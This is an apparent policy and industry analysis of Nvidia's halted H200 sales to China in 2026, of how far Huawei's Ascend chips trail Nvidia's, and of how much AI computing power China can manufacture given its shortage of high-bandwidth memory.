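Meanwhile, the gap between the products on sale in the two countries had widened. Nvidia announced in November that it had shipped its first Vera Rubin systems, which are racks of 72 Rubin chips. The H200 was one generation behind Nvidia's best chip when Trump approved it, and two behind by the time Chinese companies had received a meaningful number.

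### Nvidia stops shipping

The sales ended during a crisis at Nvidia. Jensen Huang left as chief executive on 12 November after reports of an affair with a businesswoman suspected of links to Chinese intelligence. Her Singapore-based company had bought billions of dollars' worth of Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone on to China, according to *Jensen Huang is back for Nvidia—and for US national security* (Tatlow, 2026). On 16 November the US government issued rules restricting Chinese companies' use of American chips rented abroad.

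The next day Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief and acting chief executive, told investors that "we are no longer shipping licenced Hopper data centre products to China". She gave no reason and did not say whether the decision was permanent. Technopolis News reported that on the same day Nvidia announced a board committee on national security policy and export controls.

Kress also said that the company's sales forecast for the next quarter included no licensed Hopper products. The forecast alone is weak evidence of a change, because in August Nvidia had assumed no revenue from AI chips in China for the following quarter and then sold $2.4 billion worth there. Her statement that shipments had already stopped is much stronger evidence.

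Nvidia may have called the halt because 600,000 chips were apparently stuck in Hong Kong, which gave it little reason to send more, or because the smuggling investigation had made any sale to China politically dangerous for the company. The decision was Nvidia's, and Kress did not say the US had withdrawn its licences. It is unclear whether the halt applied to the chips already in Hong Kong.

Huang returned on 23 November, after 11 days. Nvidia's board said it had consulted senior members of the US government and was confident that reinstating him posed no national security risk. *Nvidia's Huang returns to cheers in China, but political hurdles mount* (2026) reports that he came back to a more restrictive business environment on both sides, as Washington tightened access to chips and Chinese state-backed media renewed their calls for self-reliance.

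EconoTimes' *NVIDIA's Huang Defends Permitted China Chip Sales as Lawmakers Scrutinize Export Controls* (2026) reported on 2 December that Huang still defended licensed sales as a way to preserve American influence and argued that restrictions could help Huawei build a protected market. The next day he testified before the Senate Banking Committee. Its Republican chairman, Tim Scott, said in his opening statement that if advanced chips were going to China, "that door must be slammed shut", according to Hendrix's *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (2026).

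*Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Huang told Scott he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, but maintained that the company had complied with export controls. Nvidia's $2.4 billion does not include smuggled chips, so more American chips reached China than the licensed sales suggest.

By early December there had been no news of Nvidia resuming H200 shipments. The halt had probably continued after Huang returned, but he favoured the sales and Kress had never called the halt permanent. The committee also wanted to question Lutnick, whose department issues the licences, and had authorised a subpoena in case he did not appear voluntarily on 17 December.

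## How far behind Nvidia's chips are China's best chips?

Huawei's newest AI chip, the Ascend 950, does arithmetic about half as fast as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022, and about a seventh as fast as Nvidia's B300 of 2025. Epoch AI describes this as a lag of about four years. The gap in memory speed is smaller, and Huawei partly compensates for its slower chips by linking thousands of them together. In September 2026, Huawei brought forward the launch of a stronger chip, the Ascend 960DT, which should match the H200's arithmetic speed in early 2027.

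### Chip against chip

The table's figures come mainly from Epoch AI, including *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025), and from *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect*, a speech by a Huawei executive (Xu, 2025). One petaflop is 1,000 teraflops. The TPP column uses the number format in which each chip scores highest.

| Chip | Peak speed in petaflops (number format) | TPP | Memory (gigabytes) | Memory bandwidth (terabytes a second) | First shipped |
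|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei Ascend 910C | 0.75 (16-bit) | 12,000 | 128 | 3.2 | 2024 |
| Huawei Ascend 950PR | 1 (8-bit), 2 (4-bit) | 8,000 | 128 | 1.6 | Early 2026 |
| Huawei Ascend 950DT | 1 (8-bit), 2 (4-bit) | 8,000 | 144 | 4 | Second half of 2026 |
| Nvidia H100 | 0.99 (16-bit), 1.98 (8-bit) | 15,800 | 80 | 3.35 | 2022 |
| Nvidia H200 | 0.99 (16-bit), 1.98 (8-bit) | 15,800 | 141 | 4.8 | 2024 |
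| Nvidia B300 | 2.5 (16-bit), 13.5 (4-bit) | 54,000 | 288 | 8 | 2025 |
| Nvidia Rubin | About 35 (4-bit) | 140,000 | 288 | 22 | Second half of 2026 |

The size of the gap depends on the number format. Epoch AI's sevenfold gap compares 4-bit speeds, where the B300 is at its best (13.5 divided by 2 is 6.75). With 8-bit numbers, the B300 is about five times as fast as the 950, assuming it runs twice as fast as it does with 16-bit numbers. With 16-bit numbers, it is only 3.3 times as fast as the older 910C. The 4-bit comparison matters most for inference, where developers can often use less precise numbers without making the answers much worse.

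These figures are theoretical peaks, and Huawei's chips usually fall further short of them than Nvidia's do, partly because of weaker software. The 910C's theoretical 16-bit speed is 76 percent of the H100's, but DeepSeek's researchers found that it performed 60 percent as well as the H100, according to McGuire.

### How half an H100 becomes four years

Epoch AI estimates the gap in years by looking for an older Nvidia chip in roughly the same class as Huawei's 950DT. The 950DT has about half the H100's 8-bit speed and slightly more memory bandwidth. The H100 first shipped in 2022 and the 950DT in 2026, so Huawei is about four years behind.

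The lag is longer on arithmetic alone, at four to six years, because the 950 falls between the H100 and Nvidia's A100 of 2020, which had a TPP of about 5,000. On memory bandwidth, the lag is two to four years, because the 950DT falls between the H100 and the H200, which first shipped in 2024. Four years is a fair summary of the two measures, but it overstates the lag for a developer who mainly needs memory speed.

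Epoch AI's full analysis, which predates Huawei's September announcement, applies the same method to future chips. Epoch AI expected the Ascend 970, due in late 2028, to be the first Huawei chip to come close to Nvidia's B200, which launched in late 2024, again a lag of four years. It also expected Nvidia's advantage to grow from about 7 times to 17.5 times in 2027, as Rubin replaced Blackwell. The lag can stay the same in years while the multiple grows because Nvidia's chips are improving faster now than they did when they were at the level Huawei's chips are reaching.

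McGuire reached similar numbers for the Council on Foreign Relations in December 2025, before the 950 went on sale. Nvidia's best chip then had about five times the TPP of Huawei's, and he expected the gap to grow to seventeen times by the second half of 2027. He concluded that Huawei would have nothing better than the H200 until the Ascend 960 arrived in the fourth quarter of 2027, and that customers would probably not get the 960 in large numbers until 2028.

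The two studies' agreement is weaker confirmation than it looks, because both rely on what Huawei and Nvidia say about their own products. But Huawei has little reason to understate its chips, and if it is exaggerating, the real gap is wider.

### Why the 950 is weaker than the 910C

In Huawei's plans, the 950 replaces the 910C but has only two-thirds of its TPP. McGuire suggested this meant the company was struggling to make advanced chips in China. He thought TSMC might have made nearly all the earlier ones.

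Epoch AI's explanation is compatible with that. The 910C contains two logic dies of about 665 square millimetres each. The 950 relies much more on SMIC than the 910C did, and its two dies measure only about 400 square millimetres each. Manufacturers cut dies from a disc of silicon called a wafer, and tiny defects are scattered across it. A larger die is more likely to contain one, so the yield (the share of dies that work) falls exponentially with area:

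yield = e^(−defects per square millimetre × area)

Epoch AI gives the example of a 137-square-millimetre Huawei phone chip. If 70 percent of those chips worked, only 12 percent of 800-square-millimetre dies would work at the same defect density. By the same formula, about 35 percent of 400-square-millimetre dies would work, compared with 18 percent of 665-square-millimetre ones. A wafer also holds about 1.7 times as many of the smaller dies, so Huawei would get about 3.3 times as many working dies from each wafer. Each smaller die has two-thirds the TPP of a larger one, so the wafer would provide about 2.2 times as much computing power. SMIC's defect rate may be different, but the example shows why a company short of manufacturing capacity might choose to make a weaker chip.

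Memory was the other constraint. Huawei sells the 950 in two versions with the same logic dies. The 950PR is for prefill, the stage of inference when the chip processes the user's request. The 950DT is for training and for decode, the stage when the chip generates the answer. Prefill needs less memory bandwidth. Huawei calls the 950PR's memory a low-cost form of HBM, but Epoch AI thinks it is closer to the ordinary low-power memory that CXMT could already make in large amounts. In what appears to be a photograph of the chip, the memory is too far from the logic dies to be HBM. With this memory, the 950PR has the same capacity as the 910C but half the bandwidth. Huawei saves its scarce HBM for the 950DT, which has 25 percent more bandwidth than the 910C.

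Although the 950DT has a lower TPP than the 910C, it is an improvement for companies that run models in low precision. The 910C cannot process 8-bit floating-point numbers natively, so it gains no speed from them. The 950 is about a third faster with 8-bit numbers than the 910C is with 16-bit ones, and 2.7 times as fast with 4-bit numbers. Its links to other chips are also 2.5 times as fast as the 910C's.

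### Huawei moves its dates forward

On 17 September 2026 Huawei's rotating chairman, David Wang, said the company would launch the Ascend 960DT in the first quarter of 2027 and the 960PR in the third, according to AsiaOne's *China's Huawei sets 2027 launch for new AI chips* (2026). A year earlier Huawei had promised the 960 for the fourth quarter of 2027. The table compares the two plans. The 2025 plan comes from Xu's speech, and the new specifications come from ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026).

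| Chip | 2025 plan: launch and speed in petaflops | 2026 plan: launch and speed in petaflops | Memory bandwidth in the 2026 plan (terabytes a second) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 960DT | Late 2027; 2 (8-bit), 4 (4-bit) | Early 2027; 2 (8-bit), 4 (4-bit) | 9.6 |
| 960PR | Late 2027; 2 (8-bit), 4 (4-bit) | Third quarter of 2027; 2 (8-bit), 8 (4-bit) | 2.4 |
| 970 | Late 2028; 4 (8-bit), 8 (4-bit) | 2028; 3.6 (8-bit), 14 (4-bit) | 14.4 |
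| 980 | Not announced | 2029; 7.2 (8-bit), 28 (4-bit) | 38.4 |

McGuire's date for a Huawei chip better than the H200 moves forward by three quarters. The 960DT would match the H200's 8-bit speed and have twice its memory and bandwidth. Until Huawei can supply the 960DT, the H200 has nearly twice the arithmetic speed of the best new Ascend chip. After that, exported H200s would add to China's supply of good chips but would no longer be better than the best Chinese chip, at least on paper.

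The seventeenfold gap forecast for 2027 also shrinks if Huawei keeps to its plan. Epoch AI's version of the forecast divided Rubin's 35 petaflops by the 950's 2. Rubin would be about 9 times as fast as the 960DT, at 4 petaflops, and a little over 4 times as fast as the 960PR, at 8 petaflops. Rubin is probably the right comparison for all of 2027, because Epoch AI cites reports that racks using its successor, Rubin Ultra, have slipped to 2028.

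The 960PR would also reach the 4-bit speed that Huawei had planned for the 970, more than a year sooner. On that measure alone, Huawei would come close to the B200 less than three years after the B200 launched. But the 960PR's memory bandwidth is less than a third of the B200's, so it would be much worse at generating text.

A week after Huawei announced its revised plan, Somala and Bye (2026) of Epoch AI took it into account in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* and still expected Huawei to remain about four years behind until 2030. They noted that Huawei now aimed for a sevenfold improvement over two generations, up from the fourfold one its 2025 plan implied. Nearly all of the increase is in 4-bit arithmetic. Huawei slightly lowered the 970's 8-bit target, from 4 petaflops to 3.6.

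Huawei has kept to its recent schedule. It promised the 950PR for the first quarter of 2026, and Epoch AI says the chip was in mass production that quarter. It planned the 950DT for the fourth quarter, but WinBuzzer reported in *Huawei to Debut New Ascend 950DT AI Chip in August* (2026) that the chip would reach Huawei's cloud service in August.

However, customers can't build large systems as soon as a chip launches. 董 (2026) reported in *华为全联接大会* that Huawei would sell its clusters of 960 chips only from the third quarter of 2027, with the liquid-cooled version following in the fourth. Peddie (2026) pointed out in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that some of the new numbers still had no supporting datasheet and that Huawei had admitted it could not make enough chips to meet demand.

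### Larger packages

Huawei plans for the 970 to have 3.6 times the 950's 8-bit speed, but Epoch AI expects SMIC's next process to increase transistor density by only about 20 percent. The remaining factor of three would have to come from larger logic dies, more of them in each package, or a more efficient design.

The extra silicon is expensive. Larger dies have lower yields, as the 950 shows. A package with more dies and more memory has more connections that can fail during assembly, and each failure wastes more good components. Huawei shrank its dies in 2026 to make more chips, and enlarging them again would undo some of that gain unless SMIC's yields improve.

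Nvidia is also enlarging its packages, and its chips already have about twice the transistor density of Chinese chips. The largest package TSMC can make should grow from 5.5 times the maximum size of a single die in 2026 to 14 times in 2028.

### Clusters of weaker chips

Huawei has been more successful at connecting chips. Its CloudMatrix 384, built from 910Cs, delivers about 300 petaflops with 16-bit numbers, compared with 180 for a rack of 72 Nvidia B300s. White House officials therefore had some basis for judging in 2025 that Huawei's system performed as well as Nvidia's rack. But with 4-bit numbers, which the B300 handles very quickly and the 910C cannot take advantage of, the Nvidia rack delivers about 970 petaflops, more than three times as many as the CloudMatrix.

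Huawei's next system, the Atlas 950 SuperPoD, is much larger. The full version has 8,192 Ascend 950DT chips in 160 cabinets and takes up 1,000 square metres. Xu said it would have 6.7 times the computing power of the system of Rubin chips that Nvidia planned for the same year. Nvidia then called that system the NVL144, counting dies, but has since renamed it the NVL72 because it has 72 complete chips. Huawei therefore uses 114 times as many chips to get 6.7 times the computing power. By Huawei's own figures, one Rubin chip has as much computing power as 17 Ascends, which is almost exactly the gap that Epoch AI and McGuire forecast.

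The extra chips also have to exchange data. In Nvidia's rack, all 72 chips can send data to each other at once, at 0.9 terabytes a second each. Between racks, the speed drops to a ninth of that, so programmers try to keep the heaviest traffic inside one rack. The CloudMatrix's 384 chips can also all send at once, at 0.4 terabytes a second each.

Huawei could not extend this arrangement to 8,192 chips, according to Epoch AI. The SuperPoD instead groups 64 chips in a rack, 16 racks in a pod and eight pods in the full system. Each chip can send a terabyte a second into the network, but data for a distant chip passes through several shared links, any of which may be congested. Huawei has not published how fast data moves between distant chips, so outsiders cannot tell how well the whole system would perform on a single large task.

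Long connections also use a lot of power, because copper cables can't reach distant cabinets and the system has to send data as light. At the September conference, Huawei introduced optical parts that sit beside the chips. In a cluster of 960 chips, 5,500 of these parts would replace 48,000 conventional optical modules and save more than 550 kilowatts, according to 董. The cluster has 4,096 chips (杨, 2026, *2026华为全联接大会*), so the saving is about 134 watts per chip. In 2025 Huawei had described a 960 cluster of up to 15,488 chips. The smaller size may mean that the original was impractical, though Huawei could still offer larger versions later.

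Huawei says its own networking technology lets a model use 35 percent of the theoretical computing power of a 100,000-chip cluster, up from 20 percent (李, 2026, *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场！韬定律立功性能翻倍，剑指英伟达*). If so, the same chips would do 75 percent more useful work, but nearly two-thirds of their capacity would still go unused.

Customers buy these systems. Huawei said in September 2026 that it had deployed more than 1,000 clusters of the 910C and that the 950 version had entered commercial use, according to TechNode's *Huawei unveils what it calls the industry’s first NPO-based Ascend 960 supernode* (2026). A year earlier, Xu had put the number of clusters at just over 300. The 950 SuperPoD that Huawei showed publicly in July 2026 had 1,024 chips, an eighth of the number in the full design.

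### LogicFolding

Huawei's long-term plan is to stack circuits vertically. The head of its semiconductor division, He Tingbo, presented a technique called LogicFolding at a conference in Shanghai in 2026. According to Quartz, Huawei aims to use it to match the transistor density of a 1.4-nanometre process by 2031, while TSMC aims to mass-produce 1.4-nanometre chips in 2028.

LogicFolding divides a circuit between two layers of silicon and connects the layers with densely packed copper contacts. The transistors stay the same size, but twice as many fit in each square millimetre of chip area. Some signals also travel a short distance up or down instead of a long way across the chip, which saves time and power. Huawei is using the technique first in phone chips. For the 2026 version, it reports 54 percent higher density, 41 percent lower power use and a 13 percent faster clock. Epoch AI does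 not expect an Ascend chip with LogicFolding until 2030.

AI chips are much harder to stack than phone chips because they are larger and hotter. Both layers have to work, so a defect in either one can ruin the stack. If 70 percent of phone dies are good, about half of the two-layer stacks will be. At the same defect rate per square millimetre, only about 1 percent of stacks of 800-square-millimetre dies would work. Manufacturers could avoid much of this waste by testing dies before bonding, but they would still lose some stacks during bonding. An AI chip also gives off hundreds of watts of heat, compared with about 10 for a phone chip, and heat from the inner layer is difficult to remove.

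Even if LogicFolding works, Nvidia will probably stack denser circuits sooner. Its Feynman generation, due in 2028, will reportedly stack two layers of logic using TSMC's 1.6-nanometre process. Epoch AI calculates that this would give Feynman nearly four times the transistor density of the unstacked Ascend chips of the time.

### Reasons to think the gap is smaller

Huawei does worst on arithmetic speed. Memory bandwidth usually matters more when a model generates text, and the B300 has only twice the bandwidth of the 950DT. Epoch AI assumes that the B300 costs $40,000 and the 950DT $20,000. At those prices, both chips provide 0.2 gigabytes a second of bandwidth per dollar, but the B300 provides 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar. Huawei has not published a price, so these comparisons are approximate. The 950DT may be the better bargain for buyers in China, where sellers ask high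 prices for Blackwell servers.

Making separate chips for prefill and decode is also a sensible use of Huawei's limited resources. The 950PR has about the same 4-bit speed and memory bandwidth as Nvidia's RTX Pro 6000, a current Blackwell card that suits prefill, so the two are nearly equal in that role.

Large clusters suit some models better than others. Many recent models have many parts, called experts, and use only a few of them for each fragment of text. Spreading the experts over many chips leaves each chip with less to store and compute. The chips exchange many small messages, so the capacity of each link matters less than how quickly a chip can send and receive them. Epoch AI thinks such models could run well on a SuperPoD, provided the software keeps most of the traffic local.

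Jensen Huang said in 2025 that "China is right behind us. We're very, very close." Nvidia had a commercial interest in saying so, but Blablová and Rahman, who had none, also found in July 2025 that the gap was closing. They found that the best Western chip was three times as fast as the best Chinese one, down from about ten times in 2018. Memory bandwidth was growing by about 24 percent a year in Chinese chips and 13 percent in others, and they thought Chinese chips could catch up in the next generation if that continued.

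Huawei then fell further behind Nvidia in memory bandwidth. The 950DT had 25 percent more bandwidth than the 910C, released two years earlier, while Nvidia went from 8 terabytes a second with the B300 to 22 with Rubin. The 960DT would have more than twice the bandwidth of the 950DT and more than the B300, but still less than half of Rubin's.

Epoch AI estimated a threefold gap in 2025 and a sevenfold gap in 2026. The earlier figure compares the B200 with the 910C at 16 bits, and the later one compares the B300 with the 950 at 4 bits. Nvidia's 16-bit speed rose by only about 11 percent between the B200 and the B300, so the estimates differ mostly because the number format changed and the 950 is weaker than the 910C. The narrowing that Blablová and Rahman saw also depended partly on TSMC, which made many of the 910C's dies.

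### Other Chinese designers

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounts for about 80 percent of the AI computing power that Chinese companies produce, and none of its domestic rivals has clearly overtaken it in performance. In December 2025, McGuire estimated that the Siyuan 590, the best chip from Huawei's most prominent rival, Cambricon, had 80 percent of the performance of Nvidia's A100. That is about a quarter of the performance of Nvidia's H100, or a third of that of Huawei's 910C.

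Alibaba, through its subsidiary T-Head, designs AI chips, as do Baidu, Moore Threads and Biren. Large internet companies can design chips around the models they run, so their chips may be more useful to them than general specifications suggest. But all these designers face the same restrictions on foreign manufacturing as Huawei and compete with it for Chinese-made memory.

Biren's history shows how much this matters. Its BR100 of 2022 was rated at 1,024 teraflops with 16-bit numbers, slightly more than the H100. Biren had designed the chip for TSMC to manufacture, and never made it in large numbers after US restrictions cut off that supply.

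## How much AI computing power can China manufacture?

In 2026 Huawei will probably produce a little under 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia, and all Chinese designers together will produce around 5 percent as much. The biggest constraint is high-bandwidth memory (HBM). Chinese factories make very little of it, and Huawei is using up the foreign HBM it stockpiled in 2024. China's HBM production should grow quickly, but by 2028 the weakness of Huawei's chips will hold back its output almost as much as the shortage of memory.

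### Multiplying chips by performance

Epoch AI estimates that in 2026 Huawei will make 1.5 million Ascend chips, with the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, while Nvidia will make 5.9 million chips, with the computing power of 23 million H100s. Huawei would therefore produce 3.8 percent as much computing power as Nvidia, and only 6 percent even at the end of Epoch AI's range most favourable to Huawei.

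Nvidia makes 3.9 times as many chips as Huawei, and its average chip is 6.6 times as powerful, at 3.9 H100-equivalents compared with 0.59. Nvidia's total output of computing power is therefore about 26 times Huawei's. Huawei would have to make about 39 million chips a year to match Nvidia with Huawei's current mix of chips.

Huawei has nearly doubled its production from 800,000 chips in 2025, but Somala and Bye still estimate that it is around four years behind Nvidia in total output. A 26-fold gap in output is 4.7 doublings, so a four-year lag implies that Nvidia's output has doubled about every ten months.

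### Four supplies of memory

Epoch AI estimates the number of Ascend chips from the memory available to Huawei, since each model works only with certain kinds of memory. The table shows these counts multiplied by each chip's speed relative to the H100, measured in 8-bit arithmetic for the 950 and 16-bit arithmetic for the 910C.

| Chip | Memory | Chips in 2026 | H100-equivalents per chip | Total H100-equivalents |
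|---|---|---|---|---|
| 950PR | Cheaper, slower memory, probably Chinese | 750,000 | 0.51 | 380,000 |
| 910C | Foreign HBM, stockpiled or smuggled by the end of 2025 | 430,000 | 0.76 | 330,000 |
| 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 | 0.51 | 120,000 |
| 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 | 0.51 | 40,000 |

The total is about 870,000, which matches Epoch AI's figure apart from rounding. Chinese HBM supports 14 percent of this computing power, while foreign HBM and the 950PR's cheaper memory each support a little over 40 percent.

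The estimate for the 910C starts from the HBM that Chinese companies bought before US controls on it took effect at the end of 2024, about 13 million stacks of 16 gigabytes each. Epoch AI assumes that 80 percent, or 10.4 million stacks, went to Huawei. By the end of 2025 Huawei had used about 7.6 million of them in 300,000 910Bs (an older Ascend with four stacks) and 610,000 910Cs (with eight), allowing for one package in five failing during assembly. The remaining 2.8 million stacks would be enough for 280,000 more 910Cs at the same failure rate. HBM smuggled in during 2025 spared enough of Huawei's stockpile for another 150,000 910Cs.

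The smuggling figures are the weakest part of the estimate, and Epoch AI calls them speculative. It treated unusually high revenue at two memory distributors as a sign of smuggling and converted it into memory at $15 a gigabyte. Prices have since risen sharply. *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026) cites a report by The Information in which a Shenzhen broker put the price of one unit of HBM3E, a recent type of high-bandwidth memory, at about $4,000, up from several hundred dollars a year earlier. If a unit is a stack of 24 to 36 gigabytes, that is $110 to $170 a gigabyte. At such prices, the same revenue would represent far less memory, and Huawei would have made fewer than 80,000 chips with it. But smugglers that Epoch AI did not track could have brought in more memory.

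Huawei does somewhat better on memory bandwidth. Its 1.5 million chips have about as much bandwidth as 1.15 million H100s, while Epoch AI's figures imply that Nvidia's chips have about as much as 20 million H100s. That would give Huawei between 5 and 6 percent of Nvidia's total.

### Why HBM is scarce

To make HBM, a manufacturer stacks eight or more memory dies and connects them vertically. The dies can crack or warp, and one bad die can spoil the stack. In *China's CXMT Is Set to Challenge DRAM Incumbents*, Wang, Xie and Patel (2026) estimate that about 35 percent of CXMT's HBM dies are usable and that 70 percent of its stacks survive assembly. Multiplying the two gives an overall yield of about 25 percent.

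CXMT also earns more from ordinary memory than from HBM. A wafer of ordinary memory holds more than three times as many bits, and during the current worldwide shortage it sells at a higher margin. At the end of 2025, CXMT used only about 5,000 of its 265,000 wafers a month for HBM. In the prospectus for its share listing, CXMT said it planned to spend 29.5 billion yuan (about $4.1 billion) on production lines and research, but did not mention HBM. Wang and colleagues still expect the company to make much more HBM, because they think the Chinese government will press it to.

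Logic dies are probably easier for Huawei to get than HBM. About 140 of the 950's dies fit on a wafer. If 35 percent worked, each wafer would yield about 25 finished chips with two dies each, and Huawei would need about 3,300 wafers a month to make a million chips a year. *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi and colleagues, 2025) conservatively puts SMIC's capacity for advanced chips at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026. It also notes that in trade talks China had asked the US to relax its controls on HBM, but had not asked for access to TSMC or for lithography machines.

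Some evidence suggests that logic dies are also in short supply. The House Select Committee on China cited a November 2025 Wall Street Journal report that the Chinese government was rationing SMIC's capacity to give Huawei priority. SMIC also makes phone processors and chips for Huawei's rivals, so its customers can run short even if its total capacity is enough for Huawei's AI chips. Production is also slow. JP Morgan estimates, as reported by Tom's Hardware, that an Ascend takes about eight months from the start of the wafer to the finished chip, compared with about three months for a similar process at TSMC. Epoch AI accepts that its forecasts based on Chinese HBM are upper limits if logic dies or packaging run out before memory does.

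More recent evidence suggests that memory limits production. In November 2026 The Information reported that Huawei had told some customers its next flagship, the Ascend 960DT, would mostly use HBM from Samsung and SK Hynix. US rules bar both companies from selling HBM to China. Stan writes that Huawei had asked some customers to find the memory themselves. Each 960DT has 288 gigabytes of memory, which would take eight 36-gigabyte stacks and cost about $32,000 at the Shenzhen broker's price.

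Huawei is also designing its own HBM. According to TechNode's *Huawei plans to unveil HBM design to challenge Samsung and SK hynix* (2026), the design has twice the data-pin density of the chips Samsung and SK hynix currently mass-produce. More pins would let each stack deliver data faster, but Huawei would still need a Chinese manufacturer able to mass-produce the stacks.

### The dies that TSMC made

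TSMC made about 2.9 million dies for Huawei's shell company in 2023 and 2024. SemiAnalysis calculated that these were enough for 800,000 910Bs, which use one logic die each, and 1.05 million 910Cs, which use two.

TSMC's dies alone could have supplied every Ascend that Huawei shipped in 2024 and 2025. Patel and colleagues estimate that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, mostly 910Bs, and 805,000 in 2025, of which 653,000 were 910Cs. Those chips contain between 2 million and 2.2 million logic dies. Even if one package in five had failed, Huawei would have used at most 2.8 million.

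This doesn't prove that they did. Patel and colleagues think Huawei used dies from both TSMC and SMIC, and in September 2025 they expected the TSMC stock to run out within nine months.

According to Patel and colleagues, South Korea's Samsung supplied 11.4 million of the 13 million memory stacks. It shipped 7 million of them in December 2024, after the US announced the controls but before companies had to comply.

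Epoch AI expects Huawei to use up its stockpile of foreign HBM in 2026. The 910Cs made with foreign HBM account for more than a third of the computing power Huawei produces that year. To maintain its output in 2027, Huawei will have to replace them with chips that use Chinese HBM, smuggled HBM or slower memory.

### Why the estimates differ

Bloomberg Law's *US Says Export Controls to Keep Huawei AI Output Limited in 2025* (2025) reported that the Commerce Department forecast 200,000 Ascends for 2025, which is a quarter of Epoch AI's estimate. The two figures may cover different chips. The House Select Committee on the CCP, in a letter to the department, described the 200,000 as chips that Huawei could make "indigenously". If officials left out chips with TSMC dies, both estimates could be right, since 600,000 more 910Cs would have needed only 1.2 million of TSMC's 2.9 million dies. Patel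 and colleagues, who counted dies from both manufacturers, thought the official number was far too low.

Counting dies as finished chips can at least double an estimate of chip output. IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei to Double Output of Ascend AI chips in 2026*, citing Bloomberg, reported that Huawei planned to make about 600,000 910Cs in 2026 and as many as 1.6 million Ascend dies. At two dies per chip, 1.6 million dies would make at most 800,000 chips, and only if Huawei had enough memory for all of them.

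McGuire cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that Huawei could make up to 1.5 million dies in 2025 but only 200,000 to 300,000 finished chips, because of the HBM shortage. But Patel and colleagues, who work for SemiAnalysis, estimated 805,000 chips for the same year. McGuire's figure for finished chips is close to their forecast for 2026, so he may have used a different estimate or the wrong year.

His own median scenario follows the high end of the public estimates he knew of, and his aggressive scenario doubles it.

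| Source | Ascends in 2025 | Ascends in 2026 | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Commerce Department | 200,000 | No figure | Probably counts only chips made in China |
| McGuire, median | 400,000 | 1 million | Half the 2026 chips are 910Cs and half are 950s |
| McGuire, aggressive | 800,000 | 2 million | Twice the median |
| Patel and colleagues | 805,000 | 250,000 to 300,000 | Only Chinese HBM is available in 2026 |
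| Epoch AI | 800,000 | 1.5 million | Huawei also uses foreign HBM and slower memory |

McGuire's aggressive number for 2025 matches Epoch AI's central estimate. For 2026, Epoch AI's chip count is halfway between his median and aggressive cases. McGuire and Epoch AI still reach similar conclusions about Huawei's share. McGuire put Huawei at under 3 percent of Nvidia's computing power in 2026 in the median case and 4 percent in the aggressive one. For 2027, he expected 1 percent in the median case and 2 percent in the aggressive one, but he assumed that Huawei would make only 950s that year. Huawei now plans to launch the more powerful 960DT in early 2027, so his 2027 shares may be slightly low.

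Patel and colleagues expected Huawei's output to fall in 2026, whereas Epoch AI expects it to nearly double. They agree fairly well on the supply of Chinese HBM, which Epoch AI thinks will be enough for 240,000 chips, but they differ on other memory. Patel and colleagues expected the stockpile of foreign memory to run out by the end of 2025. They also dismissed slower memory as unsuitable for leading models, but Huawei designed the 950PR around it.

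The estimates of Chinese HBM agree partly because Epoch AI takes its figures for CXMT's wafers from SemiAnalysis. Epoch AI then assumes that CXMT reaches each year's wafer figure only in December, and that a wafer takes five months to become part of a finished chip. Together, these assumptions cut its estimate of Huawei's 2026 output from Chinese HBM by three quarters. If CXMT expanded earlier in the year, the true number could be well above 240,000.

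As a more independent check on the total, Epoch AI cites a Wall Street Journal report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026.

### The forecast of "a few million" 910Cs

Later evidence suggests that Huawei will make far fewer 910Cs in 2026 than the "few million" that White House officials reportedly expected. Epoch AI estimates 430,000. Even Huawei's total Ascend output would fall short of a few million, and half of it would be 950PRs, which have no HBM.

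Three million 910Cs would need 6 million logic dies and 24 million stacks of HBM, before any losses in assembly. The stockpile of foreign HBM was 13 million stacks, and Huawei had used most of its share by the end of 2025. Patel and colleagues expected CXMT to make about 2 million stacks in 2026.

Officials may have considered logic dies and ignored memory. Patel and colleagues calculated that Huawei could make more than 5 million 910Cs in 2026 if it had unlimited HBM, so "a few million" would be a reasonable estimate of what SMIC's capacity would allow, but not of how many chips Huawei could finish and sell.

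### Other Chinese designers

China produces more AI computing power than Huawei alone does. If Huawei accounts for about 80 percent of Chinese production, as Epoch AI estimates, China's total for 2026 is about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, or 4.8 percent of Nvidia's output.

Cambricon is the only other designer with a usable figure. Tom's Hardware reported that the company aimed to make 500,000 AI chips in 2026, but warned that it might be unable to finish some of them for lack of HBM. If each chip has about a quarter of an H100's computing power, all 500,000 would provide about 125,000 H100-equivalents.

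Huawei's share of Chinese output may be lower than 80 percent. *Huawei and Cambricon tighten grip on China's AI chip market* (Deng, 2026) reports a forecast by the research firm TrendForce that Chinese chip suppliers will have 56 percent of China's AI server market in 2026, chips that Chinese internet companies design for themselves will have 23 percent, and foreign suppliers will have 21 percent. The internet companies' chips would then be 29 percent of the Chinese-designed part of the market. If they were as powerful as the other Chinese chips, Huawei could have at most 71 percent of Chinese output, and the total would be at least 1.24 million H100-equivalents. Many of the internet companies' chips are probably weaker, which would bring the total back towards 1.1 million.

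A fair comparison would also include the other American chip designers. McGuire calculated that the chips Google made in 2025 had 34 percent as much computing power as Nvidia's. If that ratio held in 2026, Nvidia and Google together would produce about 31 million H100-equivalents, and China's 1.1 million would be 3.6 percent of that.

### CXMT's expansion to 2028

Wang and colleagues expect CXMT to use 30,000 wafers a month for HBM by the end of 2026, 55,000 by the end of 2027 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Its share of the world's HBM wafers would rise from 1 percent in 2025 to 12 percent. Epoch AI uses these figures and assumes that Huawei gets 75 percent of CXMT's HBM in 2026 and 65 percent in 2028, as rivals such as Cambricon and Alibaba take more. It also includes a small amount of HBM from XMC, another Chinese memory maker.

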